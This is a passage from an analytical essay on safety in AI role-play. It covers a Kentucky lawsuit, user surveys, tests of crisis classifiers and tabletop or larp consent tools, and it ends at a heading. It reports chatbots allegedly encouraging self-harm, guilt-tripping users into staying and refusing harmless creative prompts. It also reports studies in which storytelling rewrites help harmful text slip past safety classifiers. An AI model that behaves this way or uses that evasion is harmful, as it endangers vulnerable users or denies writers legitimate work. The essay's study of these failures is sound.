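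The state had blacked out many of its specific allegations, but it filed an unredacted version on 7 October 2026, and Horwitz (2026) described it for Reuters the next day. The filing cites chats from 2025. One user who felt bad about their appearance was allegedly insulted and advised to stop eating, and another who was considering self-harm was allegedly encouraged. In March 2025 a user wrote to the company's help centre that a chatbot had turned aggressive, mocked them as a mentally ill child and told them to end their life.

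In these examples, the users' distress was visible in the chat, but the fiction may have obscured how to take the cruelty. Insults can be part of what a user wants from a villain, and Wei and colleagues found that characters who dislike the user are less safe than average. But Horwitz notes that the circumstances of the chats are unclear, so we don't know whether the users chose hostile characters. Even if they did, choosing a cruel character isn't consent to encouragement of self-harm, and an insult about someone's looks stops being harmless once they have said their looks are making them miserable.

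In the help-centre email, the user stepped outside the story and told the company plainly that something was wrong. If the state's account is right, the company had at least one warning that did not depend on a model inferring the problem from the story.

Character.AI did not immediately respond to Reuters, though it has said it prioritises users' safety. The company had already announced it would remove open-ended chat for users under 18 from 24 November 2025. Kentucky alleges that children can still get in by entering a false birthdate. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to reproduce the behaviour after the filing and could not. That is mildly reassuring, but one reporter's test can't rule out rare failures. The lawsuit continues, and the state's claims remain allegations.

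### What ordinary users report

Lawsuits involve the worst outcomes, so they can't show how common these problems are or what people gain from role-play. Bhat (2025) surveyed 344 Character.AI users for *Toward an Ethic of Synthetic Relationality*, presented at the AIES conference on AI, ethics and society. Bhat asked open-ended questions about why they used the platform, what had helped them and what had made them uncomfortable, then sorted the answers into seven themes. One person's answers could fall under several themes.

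| Theme in users' answers | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Using characters as a reflection of their own feelings and needs | 89.5% |
| Feeling that they and the character were growing together | 84.5% |
| Compulsive use, or difficulty stopping | 77.0% |
| Blurred boundaries, including coercive scenes | 74.4% |
| Practising emotional skills, or replacing human contact | 63.7% |
| Mixed feelings about attachment to something not sentient | 56.9% |
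| Increasingly extreme sexual role-play, often linked to trauma | 30.2% |

These percentages don't estimate rates among all Character.AI users, because Bhat recruited through two Reddit forums, one of them for people recovering from their use of the platform, and participants chose to take part. The 77% rate of reported compulsive use may mostly reflect where Bhat recruited. The survey collected no ages or other demographic details, so it can't separate children from adults. A single researcher did the initial coding, and Bhat calls the results exploratory.

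The table also understates the benefits, because it has no separate row for them. The theme about emotional skills includes both people whom role-play helped to open up and people who withdrew from others, and some did both. One participant could talk about their fears without feeling judged, but had stopped trying to talk to "real people". Another felt comfortable being queer only around a character. A third wrote that the role-play "kept me from hurting myself some nights", and was frightened by how much they needed it. If a model abruptly ends the story at the first sign of distress, it could take away something that is helping a user like that.

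One participant knew that the conversation was not real, but wrote that the character "has always felt real to me". This person would learn nothing new from a reminder that the character is an AI. Others felt guilty about leaving, and one described a character who promised to be lonely and wait forever. The platform added to this pressure with an account-deletion message that mentioned "the love that we shared".

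Some participants had tried to set limits inside the role-play. One reported that the character "kept pushing" after the participant stated a boundary. The boundary was a clear safety signal, but the character treated it as part of the scene.

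## How to tell fiction from a real risk

A stated boundary is one of the few safety signals that need no interpretation. *RoleFUZZER* (2026), which tests whether models keep to the written rules of a role, includes a role in which the model must de-escalate immediately if the player uses the safeword "lantern", says they are under 18, want milder content or are uncomfortable, asks to pause or stop, or shows real distress. The player states most of these signals outright, but distress is often less explicit.

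When the user has stated nothing outright, the model has to judge separately whether the content would be harmful no matter who had it and how likely this particular user is to be in danger.

### Lifting the passage out of the story

A model can judge a passage by imagining it without the characters or plot. If the passage would do the same harm on its own, the model should leave it out of the story. The model doesn't need to guess why the user wants it, because harmful instructions work just as well when an honest novelist asked for them, and other people may read the novel. A user who asks for real methods should therefore get the same answer whether or not they say they are building a character.

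Suppose the alchemist poisons a duke. In one version of the scene, he fills the duke's cup with a steady hand, chats about the harvest, and keeps glancing at the door while the duke complains of the heat. Another version gives the substance, where to get it, how to prepare it and how much to use. The second version would still work as instructions if it were taken out of the story, whereas the first would only describe a sinister man pouring a drink.

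The drama needs very little of that technical detail. The scene is frightening because the alchemist is calm and the duke trusts him. His impatience with a clumsy apprentice can convince readers that he knows his trade, and so can an invented root with an invented smell. One way to check whether a scene needs a real substance is to replace it with a made-up one and see whether the scene gets worse. Sometimes it does, as in a historical novel about a real poisoning, which needs the name of the poison and probably its symptoms. Including these is usually fine, because knowing the name of a famous poison doesn't enable anyone to use it, but knowing the dose and preparation might.

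The test shows what harm a passage could do, but someone still has to decide how much harm to allow. A scene in which a burglar explains how to open a cheap padlock technically fails the test, though the harm is small and the instructions are easy to find elsewhere. A developer could reasonably allow that scene and still refuse a similar one about explosives.

Another advantage is that nobody has to decide whether a text counts as fiction, which is hard. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) looked for requests for fiction in 573,000 real English-language conversations with chatbots. Keywords were unreliable because "script", for example, can mean a film script or a computer program. The researchers gave a classifying model a definition that covered anything "imaginative, speculative, or not grounded in real-world facts". This definition is sensible for studying what people read, but if safety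 rules exempted everything it covers, almost any harmful request could qualify after a little rewording.

People seem to recognize harmful content in a story more easily than automatic classifiers do. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 answers from language models, half of them harmful, and had another model rewrite them in a storytelling style. Human labels for the rewritten answers matched the original labels in every case. Three of the four safety classifiers they tested missed more of the harmful answers after the rewrite. The miss rate rose from 12% to 36% for HarmBench's classifier, from 50% to 70% for ShieldGemma, and from 2% to 12% for WildGuard. For the fourth, LLaMA Guard, the false alarm rate rose instead, from 12% to 18%. The exact sizes of these changes are uncertain because the sample was small. WildGuard's increase, for example, was from one miss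 to six among 50 harmful answers.

Eiras and colleagues also rewrote the answers as bulleted lists, and all four classifiers became one or two points more accurate. The gain could easily be chance, but it suggests applying the test literally, by having one model write a plain list of what a passage would teach a reader and then classifying the list. They did not try this on stories, but the experiment seems easy to run.

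Two more recent papers describe similar errors. An error analysis in *GLiGuard* (2026) traces false alarms mainly to alarming words in harmless contexts, and misses to jailbreaks, including harmful requests inside elaborate fictional narratives. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) compared seven safety classifiers and found that some relied on the apparent task or the user's apparent intent instead of what the response said. One of them, PolyGuard, flagged nearly all the safe responses to several role-based prompts. A classifier should not flag or pass text just because it is framed as fiction.

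### Signals about the user, and their innocent readings

To estimate whether the user is hurt, the model needs evidence about the user, and each piece of evidence usually has an innocent explanation. Reading "pour rum on it" apart from the pirate story would not reveal whether the user is hurt.

| Signal | Why it may matter | Innocent reading |
|---|---|---|
| Real names, dates or places | A real plan needs a real target and a real day | Writers set stories in their own town, and fan fiction uses living celebrities |
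| A change from narration to the first-person present | The user may have stopped speaking as the character | Many novels and role-plays use this voice throughout |
| Questions about whether something would really work | The user may intend to try it | Careful writers check their facts |
| Signs of age, such as homework or a bedtime | The user may be a child | Teachers and parents mention homework, and adults play teenagers |
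| Distress that the plot does not explain | The feelings may be the user's own | The character may have a backstory that the user has not written yet |

The change of voice is probably the weakest of these signs in role-play, where users usually say "I" when speaking as a character. The soaked-rag message also gives a duration, "like 20 min", and the user had mentioned making dinner, so they may well have been holding a knife. But the twenty minutes could also have passed on the ship in the story.

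The present tense matters because a past crisis and a current one call for different replies. For this reason, *CRADLE Bench*, by Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues (2025), adds time labels to examples that clinicians annotated for seven kinds of crisis, including suicidal thoughts and domestic violence. They describe it as the first benchmark of its kind to include such labels. A survivor of abuse who writes a scene about it ten years later may use much the same words as someone who is being abused now.

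Real feelings behind a story are not in themselves a danger. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) examines accounts by users of companion chatbots. One user approached painful experiences through fictional scenarios "because the distance makes them easier to process". The study also describes scenes that let users communicate distress before they could disclose it directly. The first user might be managing well and a user who cannot yet speak directly may need help soon, yet their scenes could look identical.

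### Combining the signals

Every signal of real risk has a possible innocent explanation, so a model that considers the signals one at a time can dismiss them all. The following example uses invented numbers.

Suppose that 1% of users in conversations like this one are in real danger. This is the prior, the probability before the model sees any signals. The model then notices three signals, with likelihood ratios of 4, 5 and 6. A likelihood ratio is how many times as common a signal is among users in danger as among safe users.

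The calculation is easiest in odds, meaning the probability that the user is in danger divided by the probability that they are not. A prior of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. Each signal multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{1}{99} \times 4 \times 5 \times 6 = \frac{120}{99}$$

Solving for $p$ gives $120/219$, or about 55%.

| Signal | Likelihood ratio | Probability of danger from this signal alone | Probability after this signal and those above it |
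|---|---|---|---|
| A real place | 4 | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| A change to the first-person present | 5 | 4.8% | 16.8% |
| Asking whether it would really work | 6 | 5.7% | 54.8% |

None of these signals would raise the probability above 6% by itself, but together they make danger slightly more likely than not.

### When the probability is high enough to act

The probability at which a model should act depends on the cost of each error. Let $F$ be the cost of acting when the user is safe, and $M$ the cost of carrying on when the danger is real. If acting would prevent the harm, the expected cost of acting is $(1-p)F$ and the expected cost of carrying on is $pM$. Acting is better when

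$$pM > (1-p)F, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

A check-in interrupts the story only briefly, so set $F$ at 1 and $M$ at 10. The threshold is then 1/11, or about 9%. In the example, the first signal would not justify a check-in but the second would. (A later section covers what a check-in should say.)

A full stop, where the model ends the scene and deals only with the real situation, is much worse than a check-in for a user who is safe. With $F$ at 10 and $M$ at 10, the threshold is 50%, which the third signal passes. Here $M$ should include only the harm that a full stop would prevent and a check-in would not. If a check-in could prevent all the harm, there would be no reason to stop the story.

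A check-in also produces new evidence. Suppose the model asks after the second signal, when the probability that the user is in danger is 17%, and the user answers that only Mara is hurt. If safe users are five times as likely to give that answer as users in danger, the probability falls to about 4%, and the story can go on. Some risk remains because people in trouble sometimes say they are fine.

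The arithmetic is only as good as its inputs, and there are at least four ways to get them wrong.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that one signal doesn't make another more likely, either among safe users or among users in danger. Real signals often break this assumption. For example, *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) simulates a user with depression by inserting mentions of withdrawal from others, poor concentration, poor appetite, low motivation and bad sleep into requests for everyday help. Someone with flu might have all five, so counting them as independent signs would seriously overestimate the evidence for depression. In the invented example, if the change of voice always accompanied the real place, it would add no evidence, and the final probability would be 20% instead of 55%. The model should then check in but not stop. Correlation can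 also make multiplying the ratios underestimate the risk, because a date and a purchase may each mean little alone but a great deal together.

The prior may be wrong too. If only one user in a thousand were in danger, the same three signals would raise the probability to about 11%. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of the prior for role-play, and it surely differs between a pirate game and a companion app.

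A model can also make the mistake of counting only alarming signals. Some will appear by chance over several hundred messages, so a model that does this will eventually interrupt every user. It has to count reassuring evidence too, such as the user joking about the plot or planning the next chapter. Such evidence has a likelihood ratio below 1, so it lowers the estimated risk.

Finally, people will disagree about how much worse it is to miss a real danger than to check in needlessly. If it is 100 times as bad, the threshold falls just below 1%, and the model would check in with every user before seeing any signal. At three times as bad, the threshold is 25%, and the first two signals would not be enough. The formula doesn't determine which ratio is right, but to use it, a developer must state how many needless check-ins it would accept to catch one real case. That seems better than leaving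 the trade-off implicit.

### How well classifiers detect people at risk

The invented example closely resembles a result from real data. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) studied Ash, a chatbot built for mental-health support. Clinicians reviewed 600 random conversations without seeing an automated judge's verdicts, and confirmed risk of suicide or self-harm in six (1%). The judge flagged all six, and also five of the other 594. It therefore cleared 99.2% of the conversations without confirmed risk, but only 55% of its flags were correct.

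A flag from this judge therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 119, almost the same as the three invented signals combined. This is about as good as a detector of rare events is likely to get, yet nearly half of its flags were false alarms. Six cases are also too few to show that it misses nothing, since the confidence interval for its detection rate goes down to 54%. Four of the six researchers work for the company that makes Ash. Ash's users come to talk about their own lives, not to tell stories.

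Tests of other filters show the trade-off between misses and false alarms. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested three filters on 1,800 simulated messages, half of them from people in crisis. They also calculated how many flags would be correct if 2% of messages came from people in crisis.

| Filter | Crises detected | Harmless messages cleared | Flags that would be real |
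|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation model | 41.9% | 99.9% | 89.5% |
| Verily's filter | 99.0% | 99.2% | 71.6% |
| NVIDIA's NeMo guardrail | 75.9% | 75.6% | 6.0% |

Flags from OpenAI's model are the most likely to be correct, but it missed more than half of the crises. Verily's filter looks like the best compromise, though Verily employs most of the researchers. The test was also easy, because about 91% of the crisis messages stated the risk explicitly and the harmless ones concerned things like appointments and insurance. In a second set of messages, all related to mental health, Verily's filter cleared only 85.9% of the harmless ones. If 2% of messages were crises, only about 12% of its flags would be correct. Dark fiction resembles a crisis much more closely than an insurance query does, so a filter like this would probably do worse on it.

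Models miss more crises when users describe them indirectly. *InvisibleBench* (2025), a benchmark for AI systems that support caregivers, tested how four models respond to users in crisis. On average, they detected 36.9% of explicit statements but only 13.8% of masked ones, such as a user saying they don't know "how much longer". Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, detecting 58.3% and 31.2% respectively. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that the same model responded appropriately to 98.7% of single messages involving clear risk. The two tests use different conversations and define success differently, so neither gives a general error rate for the model. All four models are at least a year old.

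In its evaluation, Anthropic classes fiction as ambiguous, along with research questions and indirect expressions of distress. It published scores for clear-risk requests and for benign ones, which its models refused less than 0.1% of the time. It published none for the ambiguous group, which matters most for role-play.

The closest test is a more recent one by Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, which simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models released up to July 2026. Newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, a large improvement on the models of 2024. But they were still willing to help with creative writing even when details suggested that it was about the user's own suicide. Transluce calls this a grey area, and rightly, because writing such a story may help some people. Its chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann,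 said of cases where the distress should have been apparent, "Models aren't great at detecting that", according to Axios' *Study* (2026).

Schwettmann also told Axios that, during the research, a friend shared suicide fiction that Claude had been writing for them. The story included a prediction of how Schwettmann might react. A real person's name in such a story is one of the signals in the table above, and this was the name of someone the friend knew. The name alone doesn't show that the friend was in danger, but it is a good reason to ask.

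A rule with two thresholds also needs a measure of how severe the risk is, and moderation tools are poor at this. In *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026), a psychiatrist sorted 516 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide into four levels, from general indicators of risk to an attempt. Commercial moderation tools separated the more severe posts from the less severe with an F1 score of 0.86, but scored only 0.40 at identifying the exact level because they put too many posts in the most severe category. A role-play product that relied on them would stop stories where a check-in was enough. Language models with instructions based on clinical criteria did better without further training, but still reached only 0.56.

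### The objection from privacy and dark fiction

A horror writer who writes about murder and despair every evening will show these signals constantly, and could fairly object to software speculating about their mental health.

Part of the complaint is about bad judgments of content, and that part is clearly justified. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026) tests AI tools on tasks for designers of interactive stories. Claude Fable 5 refused four of its harmless creative prompts as "violative cyber content", and kept doing so over several attempts. OpenAI's GPT image 2 refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital. Outside the story, the map would be a drawing of some corridors. Judging the content apart from the story would have prevented these refusals without requiring any guesses about the writers.

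Check-ins are harder to defend, because most of them go to people who are fine. If the probability that a user is at risk is 17%, about five in six check-ins are needless. They also burden some writers more than others, since a writer of light comedy would hardly ever see one. A model can reduce this unfairness by comparing each user's writing with what they wrote earlier. A sudden switch to the first-person present might be evidence of real risk, but not if the user has written that way since the opening line. And when a user has explained that they are writing a novel about grief, the model should remember this and not ask again each time the story includes a funeral.

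The model has to interpret the user's words to reply, so intrusiveness depends more on what happens to its conclusion. The user can correct a mistake if the model asks a question in the chat, but not if the conclusion goes into a hidden risk score or a report to someone else. The consequences can be much more serious under Anthropic's age rules. When a user of its Claude app says they are under 18, the company's classifiers flag the account for review, and the company disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors. It has also been developing a classifier for subtler signs of age. Losing an account is a serious matter for an adult who was playing a teenager, so by the threshold rule the company should demand much stronger evidence for disabling an account than for asking a question.

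Partnership on AI (2026), which develops industry guidance, notes that chatbot products detect and respond to risk in different and often opaque ways. Writers can't adapt to rules they can't see, so developers should at least publish what triggers an interruption. But it also points out that millions of people, many of them never in treatment, use these systems as their main or only mental-health support. For some of them, only the model may be in a position to detect that the story has changed.

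Anthropic's app shows a banner with crisis resources when its classifier detects possible suicidal thoughts or fiction centred on suicide or self-harm. A low threshold for showing the banner is reasonable because a novelist can ignore it and keep writing. But it does less for someone in danger than a direct question would, so it can't replace the check-in.

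## Consent and exit tools in tabletop and live role-play

People who role-play together have to make the same judgment about when to ask, and they have worked on it for decades. In a tabletop game, players sit together and describe what their characters do. A game master usually leads the game, describing the world and speaking for everyone else in it. In live-action role-play, or larp, players physically act out their characters. When a prisoner in a larp begs a guard to stop, the player acting the guard may not know, even face to face, whether the character or the person is begging.

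Players have mostly dealt with this by making it easy to say what others would have to guess. Designers have published the rules for many of these tools, so we can see who may use each one and what everyone else must then do.

### Lines and Veils

The game designer Ron Edwards introduced Lines and Veils in 2003, in a supplement to his tabletop game Sorcerer. Before play, the group discusses content that its members don't want. A Line keeps a topic out of the game. A Veil allows the topic in the story but keeps the details out of sight. *Safety and Calibration tools*, a guide for players from the convention Big Bad Con, describes this as a "fade to black". Under a Veil, a torturer can lead a prisoner into a cell, and the next scene opens the following morning.

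According to White (2020), in *The Discourse of Player Safety in the Forge Diaspora, 2003-2013*, Edwards defined a Line as a limit for a particular group, so two groups can play the same game with different Lines. Anyone in the group may ask for a Line, and the game master and the other players must keep to it. Edwards's definitions don't specify whether a player must give a reason. Many groups now use a written consent checklist for the same purpose, and Haarman (2025), in *Special Issue on Consent in Analog Role-Playing Games*, points out that these typically require no justification. A player can tell the organisers, without explaining why, that they don't want anyone to romance their character.

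A Line works only as well as the game master can steer the story away from the topic. Haarman adds that breaking a Line can itself cause harm, because the group has ignored the player's request to avoid the topic.

### The X-Card

Lines also depend on players knowing in advance what will upset them. In 2013, John Stavropoulos, who organises games in New York, published a tool that does not require this knowledge. He told White that he designed it after feedback from conventions, where people often play with strangers. Game masters there decided how to respond when a player raised a concern, and they sometimes ignored it.

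In *Safety Tools for Simulations and Role-Playing Games*, Stavropoulos describes a procedure that starts with the game master drawing an X on an index card, putting it in the middle of the table and asking whether everyone agrees to use it. Anyone, including the game master, can then lift or tap the card when something makes them uncomfortable. The group removes that content from the story and keeps playing. The player may explain why they used the card but doesn't have to. If the others can't tell what the player objected to, they take a break, and the game master or a close friend asks them in private.

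Often no one can predict what players will object to. One player used the card when Stavropoulos described a minor character smoking, because the player was trying to quit. Stavropoulos's own trauma comes from a car accident, but it is triggered by certain kinds of snowstorm and not by cars or accidents. A list of dangerous topics would have left out both smoking and snowstorms.

This is one reason Stavropoulos doesn't use Lines himself. He also noticed that people who ruled out a topic often brought it up later, perhaps because the discussion had put it in their minds. In one comedy game, a player said she didn't want non-consensual sex in the story, and then had her own character attempt a sexual assault. She had meant that it shouldn't happen to her character. Still, he calls Lines and Veils generally excellent and thinks the X-Card would probably not exist without them.

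He has revised his advice over the years. He says that agreeing to use the card doesn't mean agreeing to everything that nobody has X-Carded, so "but you didn't use the X-Card" is no defence for someone who has upset another player. He also suggests milder uses, such as mentioning that a scene is making you nervous or asking for different content in its place. He recommends using the card early and for small things, and he may lift it on himself after describing a gory fight so that the others see using it as ordinary. In 2025, RPG Alliance Con was still giving its players much of this advice.

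Stavropoulos writes that once a player is in distress, the task is to help the person, and changing the story may come too late. When he acted out turbulence on a plane, a player grew worried that it would trigger a past trauma, and the group had to stop the game and help.

### Safewords, gestures and the Open Door

Larp players are often too spread out or too busy to use a card on a table. *Larp Safety Design Fundamentals* (Koljonen, 2020) and *Rhetorics and mechanics of player safety in the Nordic-American larp discourse* (Mochocki, 2020) describe the signals players use instead.

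| Signal | Who gives it | What the others must do |
|---|---|---|
| An emergency word, such as "hold" | Anyone who sees a real injury or danger | Repeat the word so that it carries, and stop until the emergency is over |
| "Cut" (or "red") | A player who has had enough | Stop the interaction at once |
| "Brake" | A player who wants less | Continue at a lower intensity |
| "Yellow" | A player close to their limit | Continue, but push no further |
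| Tap-out, two taps on the other player's arm | Anyone in the scene, including the player acting the aggressor | Stop and let go, then let the player leave or continue more gently |
| Lookdown, a flat hand in front of the eyes | A player who is leaving | Let them go and carry on as usual |

The emergency word is separate because everyone within earshot has to respond to it, including people who are not in the scene. When Koljonen was growing up in Finland, larpers used the English word "hold", which nobody would say by accident in a game played in Finnish or Swedish. Swedish fantasy larps often use "skarp skada", meaning "sharp injury".

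An ordinary word makes a poor safeword because a character might say it as part of the scene, as when a prisoner shouts "stop". Gnome Stew's *Are you crying for real or just pretending* raises this problem with both "stop" and "slower", but still counts "slower" as a good option because players will remember it and can add a distinctive hand gesture to make the meaning clear.

The Open Door lets any player leave without giving a signal whenever the play makes them uncomfortable, and the others must not ask why. *TTRPG Safety Toolkit Credits*, by Shaw and Bryant-Monk, attributes the tool to the larp designer Eirik Fatland. Fatland also applied the no-questions rule to "cut" and "brake".

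For the door to be open in practice, Koljonen explains, the player must be physically able to go, so the others have to be ready to untie them or unlock the room at once. Leaving must also carry no social penalty, and it should make sense in the story. A prison larp, for example, can let any player leave a cell because the character has been "called to speak to the warden". In *Conscience*, a 2018 Spanish larp inspired by the series *Westworld*, players of androids could leave any scene by saying "battery low". The others understood that the player needed to go, and the exit still made sense in the story.

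Koljonen also gives the best argument for never asking players why they used a signal. If only serious reasons counted, using a signal would reveal that the player had one. A rape survivor might then stay in a bad scene to avoid disclosing the rape. If players also tap out for minor reasons, such as someone standing on their foot, others can't infer a serious reason from a tap.

However, a player can't tap out of something that has already happened. Larps that rely on the tap-out therefore need a rule against surprises, such as grabbing someone from behind. In some, players act out violence or intimacy in slow motion, which gives the other person time to respond.

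### The OK check-in

In the OK check-in, someone else asks whether a player is okay, which helps players who can't bring themselves to say a safeword. According to Koljonen, it appeared in American larps around 2009 or 2010 and probably came from scuba diving. Maury Brown, Sarah Lynne Bowman and Harrison Greene adapted it in 2016 for a larp called *New World Magischola*, because they expected players to see each other cry and not know whether the player was upset or only the character.

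In By Night Studios' *OK Check-In*, one player makes eye contact with another and forms the OK sign, with thumb and index finger touching. The other player answers with a thumbs-up if play can continue, or a thumbs-down if they are not OK and the first player should help them out of the scene. A flat hand means they aren't sure. Koljonen says to treat this as a thumbs-down, because most people find it easier to say "meh" than to admit that they are suffering. Choosing among three answers also makes players stop and think about how they feel, which they may not have noticed while absorbed in the scene.

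Organisers have to plan what happens after a thumbs-down. When Koljonen and others ran the vampire larp *End of the Line* in New Orleans, they gave players a scripted offer to walk the person to the off-game room, where an organiser with listening skills and a supply of cookies was waiting. Players could also show a thumbs-down without waiting to be asked. Other larps have slightly different rules. At Dystopia Rising Texas, a thumbs-down pauses the scene, but a flat hand may only mean that it should slow down.

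Koljonen says players should check whenever they wonder whether someone is really unhappy, because a person who is fine will be glad that somebody cared. But Mochocki reports that many American players criticised the check-in for breaking their immersion. Someone enjoying the part of an abused prisoner, for example, may not want the guard to ask if everything is OK. Defenders of the check-in reply that two quick gestures hardly interrupt play. That is fairly convincing for a larp, but less so for a text role-play, where a check-in has to appear in the same text as the story.

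The gestures also require a free hand and a clear view. Koljonen considers the check-in useless in a chaotic fight, and worse than useless if players were counting on it.

### Calibration before play and debriefing after it

In calibration, players agree on what a scene may contain and how intense it may get. They might discuss what others may do to their bodies, which stories they are willing to take part in, or how much screaming they can stand.

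Mochocki attended a 2017 convention in Berlin where calibration was compulsory before scenes of violence, intimacy or feeding (vampires drinking blood). A player who wanted to start one stepped out of character and asked, "violence?" If the other player said "no, thanks", the scene did not happen. If they said "yes, please", the two discussed the details and kept to the lowest intensity that everyone involved could accept. Calibration prevents more than a safeword can, because the other player can refuse before anything happens. It is also the most disruptive of these tools, since the players stop role-playing during the discussion.

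Organisers also use the time before a larp to teach the signals. Koljonen insists that players practise them together because they are unlikely to use them otherwise, and an unused safety tool is worse than none, since it makes people feel safer than they are. She has players say "it's not about me" aloud, so that they don't take it personally when someone opts out, and teaches them to answer a stated boundary with "thank you". She also refuses to let players add their favourite tools on the day, even ones she helped design, because each extra rule is one more thing to remember and people who missed the announcement won't know it.

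After the game, organisers may hold a debriefing, where players talk out of character about what they went through. It is mainly meant to help them with bleed, the larpers' term for feelings that carry over from the story, such as grief for a fictional friend.

Opinions differ on how much debriefing players need. White describes a 2017 exchange in which a writer named Strand accused two debriefing advocates of underestimating players' ability to take care of their own emotions. But Strand accepted that organisers should support people who had played guards and villains. Haarman, citing Fatland, thinks a debriefing is unlikely to work if one participant has no interest in what the others experienced. Some designers skip debriefing when a game is meant to be light.

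### From safewords to consent agreed beforehand

Mochocki divides the recent history of larp safety into three periods, based on discussions among Nordic and American designers. Around 2010, designers accepted that players would sometimes get hurt and expected them to know their limits and use a safeword. *Kapo*, a Danish larp from 2011, put players in a detention camp where guards systematically abused prisoners. A player who couldn't take any more could go to an off-game room for coffee, hugs and a friendly conversation, then return to the camp.

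Around 2014, responsibility began to shift towards the player who starts an intense interaction, and the check-in became popular. The designer Järvelä's change of mind shows why. In a 2012 essay, he called it irresponsible for players not to know their own limits. Two years later, he republished the essay and added a preface in which he said he should have emphasised how poorly even experienced players can predict their reactions under stress. If he is right, neither a safeword nor a list of limits is enough on its own.

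According to Mochocki, from 2016 designers tried to prevent harm altogether. They introduced consent mechanics like the ones in Berlin and held whoever crossed a boundary responsible for it. Mochocki also counted how often the word "safety" appeared in the books of the main Nordic larp conference, and found that it rose from about once every 50 pages in 2010 to more than once every three pages in 2018. Designers were writing about safety far more, but the count doesn't measure whether players were any safer.

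Bowman and Hugaas (2025), in *Philosophies of Psychological Safety in Analog Role-Playing Game Discourses*, agree that attitudes shifted but think this history is too tidy. They took part in the debates and remember more voices and a less linear change. The articles Mochocki cites did not reflect how everyone designed larps, and readers often disputed them. Bowman and Hugaas also reject the label "avoid all risks" for the third period. As far as they know, no article recommended avoiding all risks, only reducing harm while keeping the benefits of consensual play.

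Bowman and Hugaas acknowledge that they are not neutral, and Bowman helped develop the check-in. But the dates partly support them. The check-in existed by 2010, and designers were still spreading new stop signals, such as the tap-out, in 2016. New tools joined the old ones instead of replacing them, and Mochocki warns against treating his periods as precise. His account is more reliable on which tools designers promoted than on what most larpers believed.

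### What "tested" means for these tools

Nordic larpers have used safewords since the 1990s, and Stavropoulos has seen the X-Card used hundreds of times. When designers call a tool tested, they generally mean that people tried it in a game and could use it. Koljonen tells designers to test their signals in the actual setting, because players may miss a gesture in the dark or in a crowd. These tests show whether a tool is usable, but finding out whether it reduces harm would require comparing similar games with and without it.

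Haarman writes that whether safety tools can limit harm "remains unanswered". She compares them to scaffolding, since a building site can have accidents despite its scaffolding or avoid them by luck without any. A group that has never had a serious incident therefore can't conclude much about its tools.

The tools could work as intended without reducing harm overall. Koljonen has consistently found that players become braver when they know they can leave. Stavropoulos says the X-Card sometimes leads to more intense play, though he has rarely seen this. If players use the added safety to go further, they may get hurt as often as before. Many would still consider that an improvement, because they came for the intensity.

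In an online survey published in 2026, researchers asked more than 400 tabletop players about facilitation, psychological safety, group cohesion and creativity, and the resulting model puts the facilitator at the centre. A good game master plausibly makes players feel safer, but a correlational survey can't establish this, because players who already feel safe may rate their game master more generously, and groups of old friends may score well on everything. The survey also measures how safe players feel rather than how safe they are. Bowman and Hugaas stress that psychological safety is a perception, so a player can feel safe until something goes wrong.

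A large convention could probably run a better study by randomly assigning tables to the X-Card or a different tool, then contacting all the players a few weeks later, including those who left early. The study would need many tables, since serious harm is probably rare.

### Objections from players

Some players object to the tools. White quotes a 2016 Reddit thread that introduced the X-Card as "The Most Absurd Thing I Have Ever Seen". Critics in the thread said the card treated adults like children and let one person derail a game that the game master had spent hours preparing. At one convention, a game master slammed a torn-up X-Card in front of an organiser. White notes that most of the critics were thinking of stable groups who can talk things over, whereas Stavropoulos designed the card for strangers. Stavropoulos says many game masters feel freer with the card because they no longer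 have to guess what everyone is thinking.

A more serious problem is that the people who most need a tool may not use it. Bowman and Hugaas list freezing among people's reactions to feeling threatened, and a player who has frozen can't be relied on to say "cut". Others have learned to say yes when they mean no. Koljonen sees this especially in women and members of minorities, who have often found it safer to put up with discomfort than to draw attention to it. Status also matters, because popular players have more friends to back them up if they interrupt a scene. Some players will tolerate a game master they hate because they are desperate to play and know of no other group.

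The check-in partly addresses the difficulty of saying "cut", because the other player has to act first. Stavropoulos also moves the X-Card closer to less confident players. These measures probably help, but someone who can't say "cut" may also give a false thumbs-up. In *Beyond Consent*, Spencer (2025) concludes more broadly that consent is not enough, and that players and game masters should look after each other throughout a game and afterwards. This kind of care takes more effort than following a rule and is harder to teach to strangers in ten minutes.

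The designer P. H. Lee objected to the X-Card for nearly the opposite reason. According to Haarman, Lee felt that its no-questions rule resembled the way abusers silence people and make them doubt what happened. One player found the X-Card and Lines and Veils triggering in themselves and would not play at tables that used them. Partly in response, Lee proposed the Luxton Technique, in which players openly discuss traumatic material when it comes up in play.

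Stavropoulos now accepts that the card can trigger people, particularly those with trauma related to gaslighting, because the group responds to it by declaring that part of the story never happened. He recommends asking for everyone's consent to the card and offering another tool if someone prefers it. His rule also lets players explain if they want to. The two designers' positions are closer than they seem, since a player can be free to talk without having to. But their approaches can still conflict in play, where one player may need to discuss a scene that another needs to drop immediately.

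The last objection is that mostly the players who stayed judge whether the tools work. Bowman and Hugaas describe groups that say they don't have "those kinds of problems", and point out that people who felt unsafe have often left. The survey of tabletop players may have the same bias if it mainly reached people who still play. Organisers could reduce this bias by asking former players why they stopped coming, though those who were hurt the most may be the least willing to answer.

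## How a model should step out of the story

Larpers can agree on exit signals among themselves before a game, but most of a chat model's rules are set before the user types anything. The company that trained the model sets the outer limits. An operator, a company that builds a product on that model, can then add its own instructions, and the user's wishes come last.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

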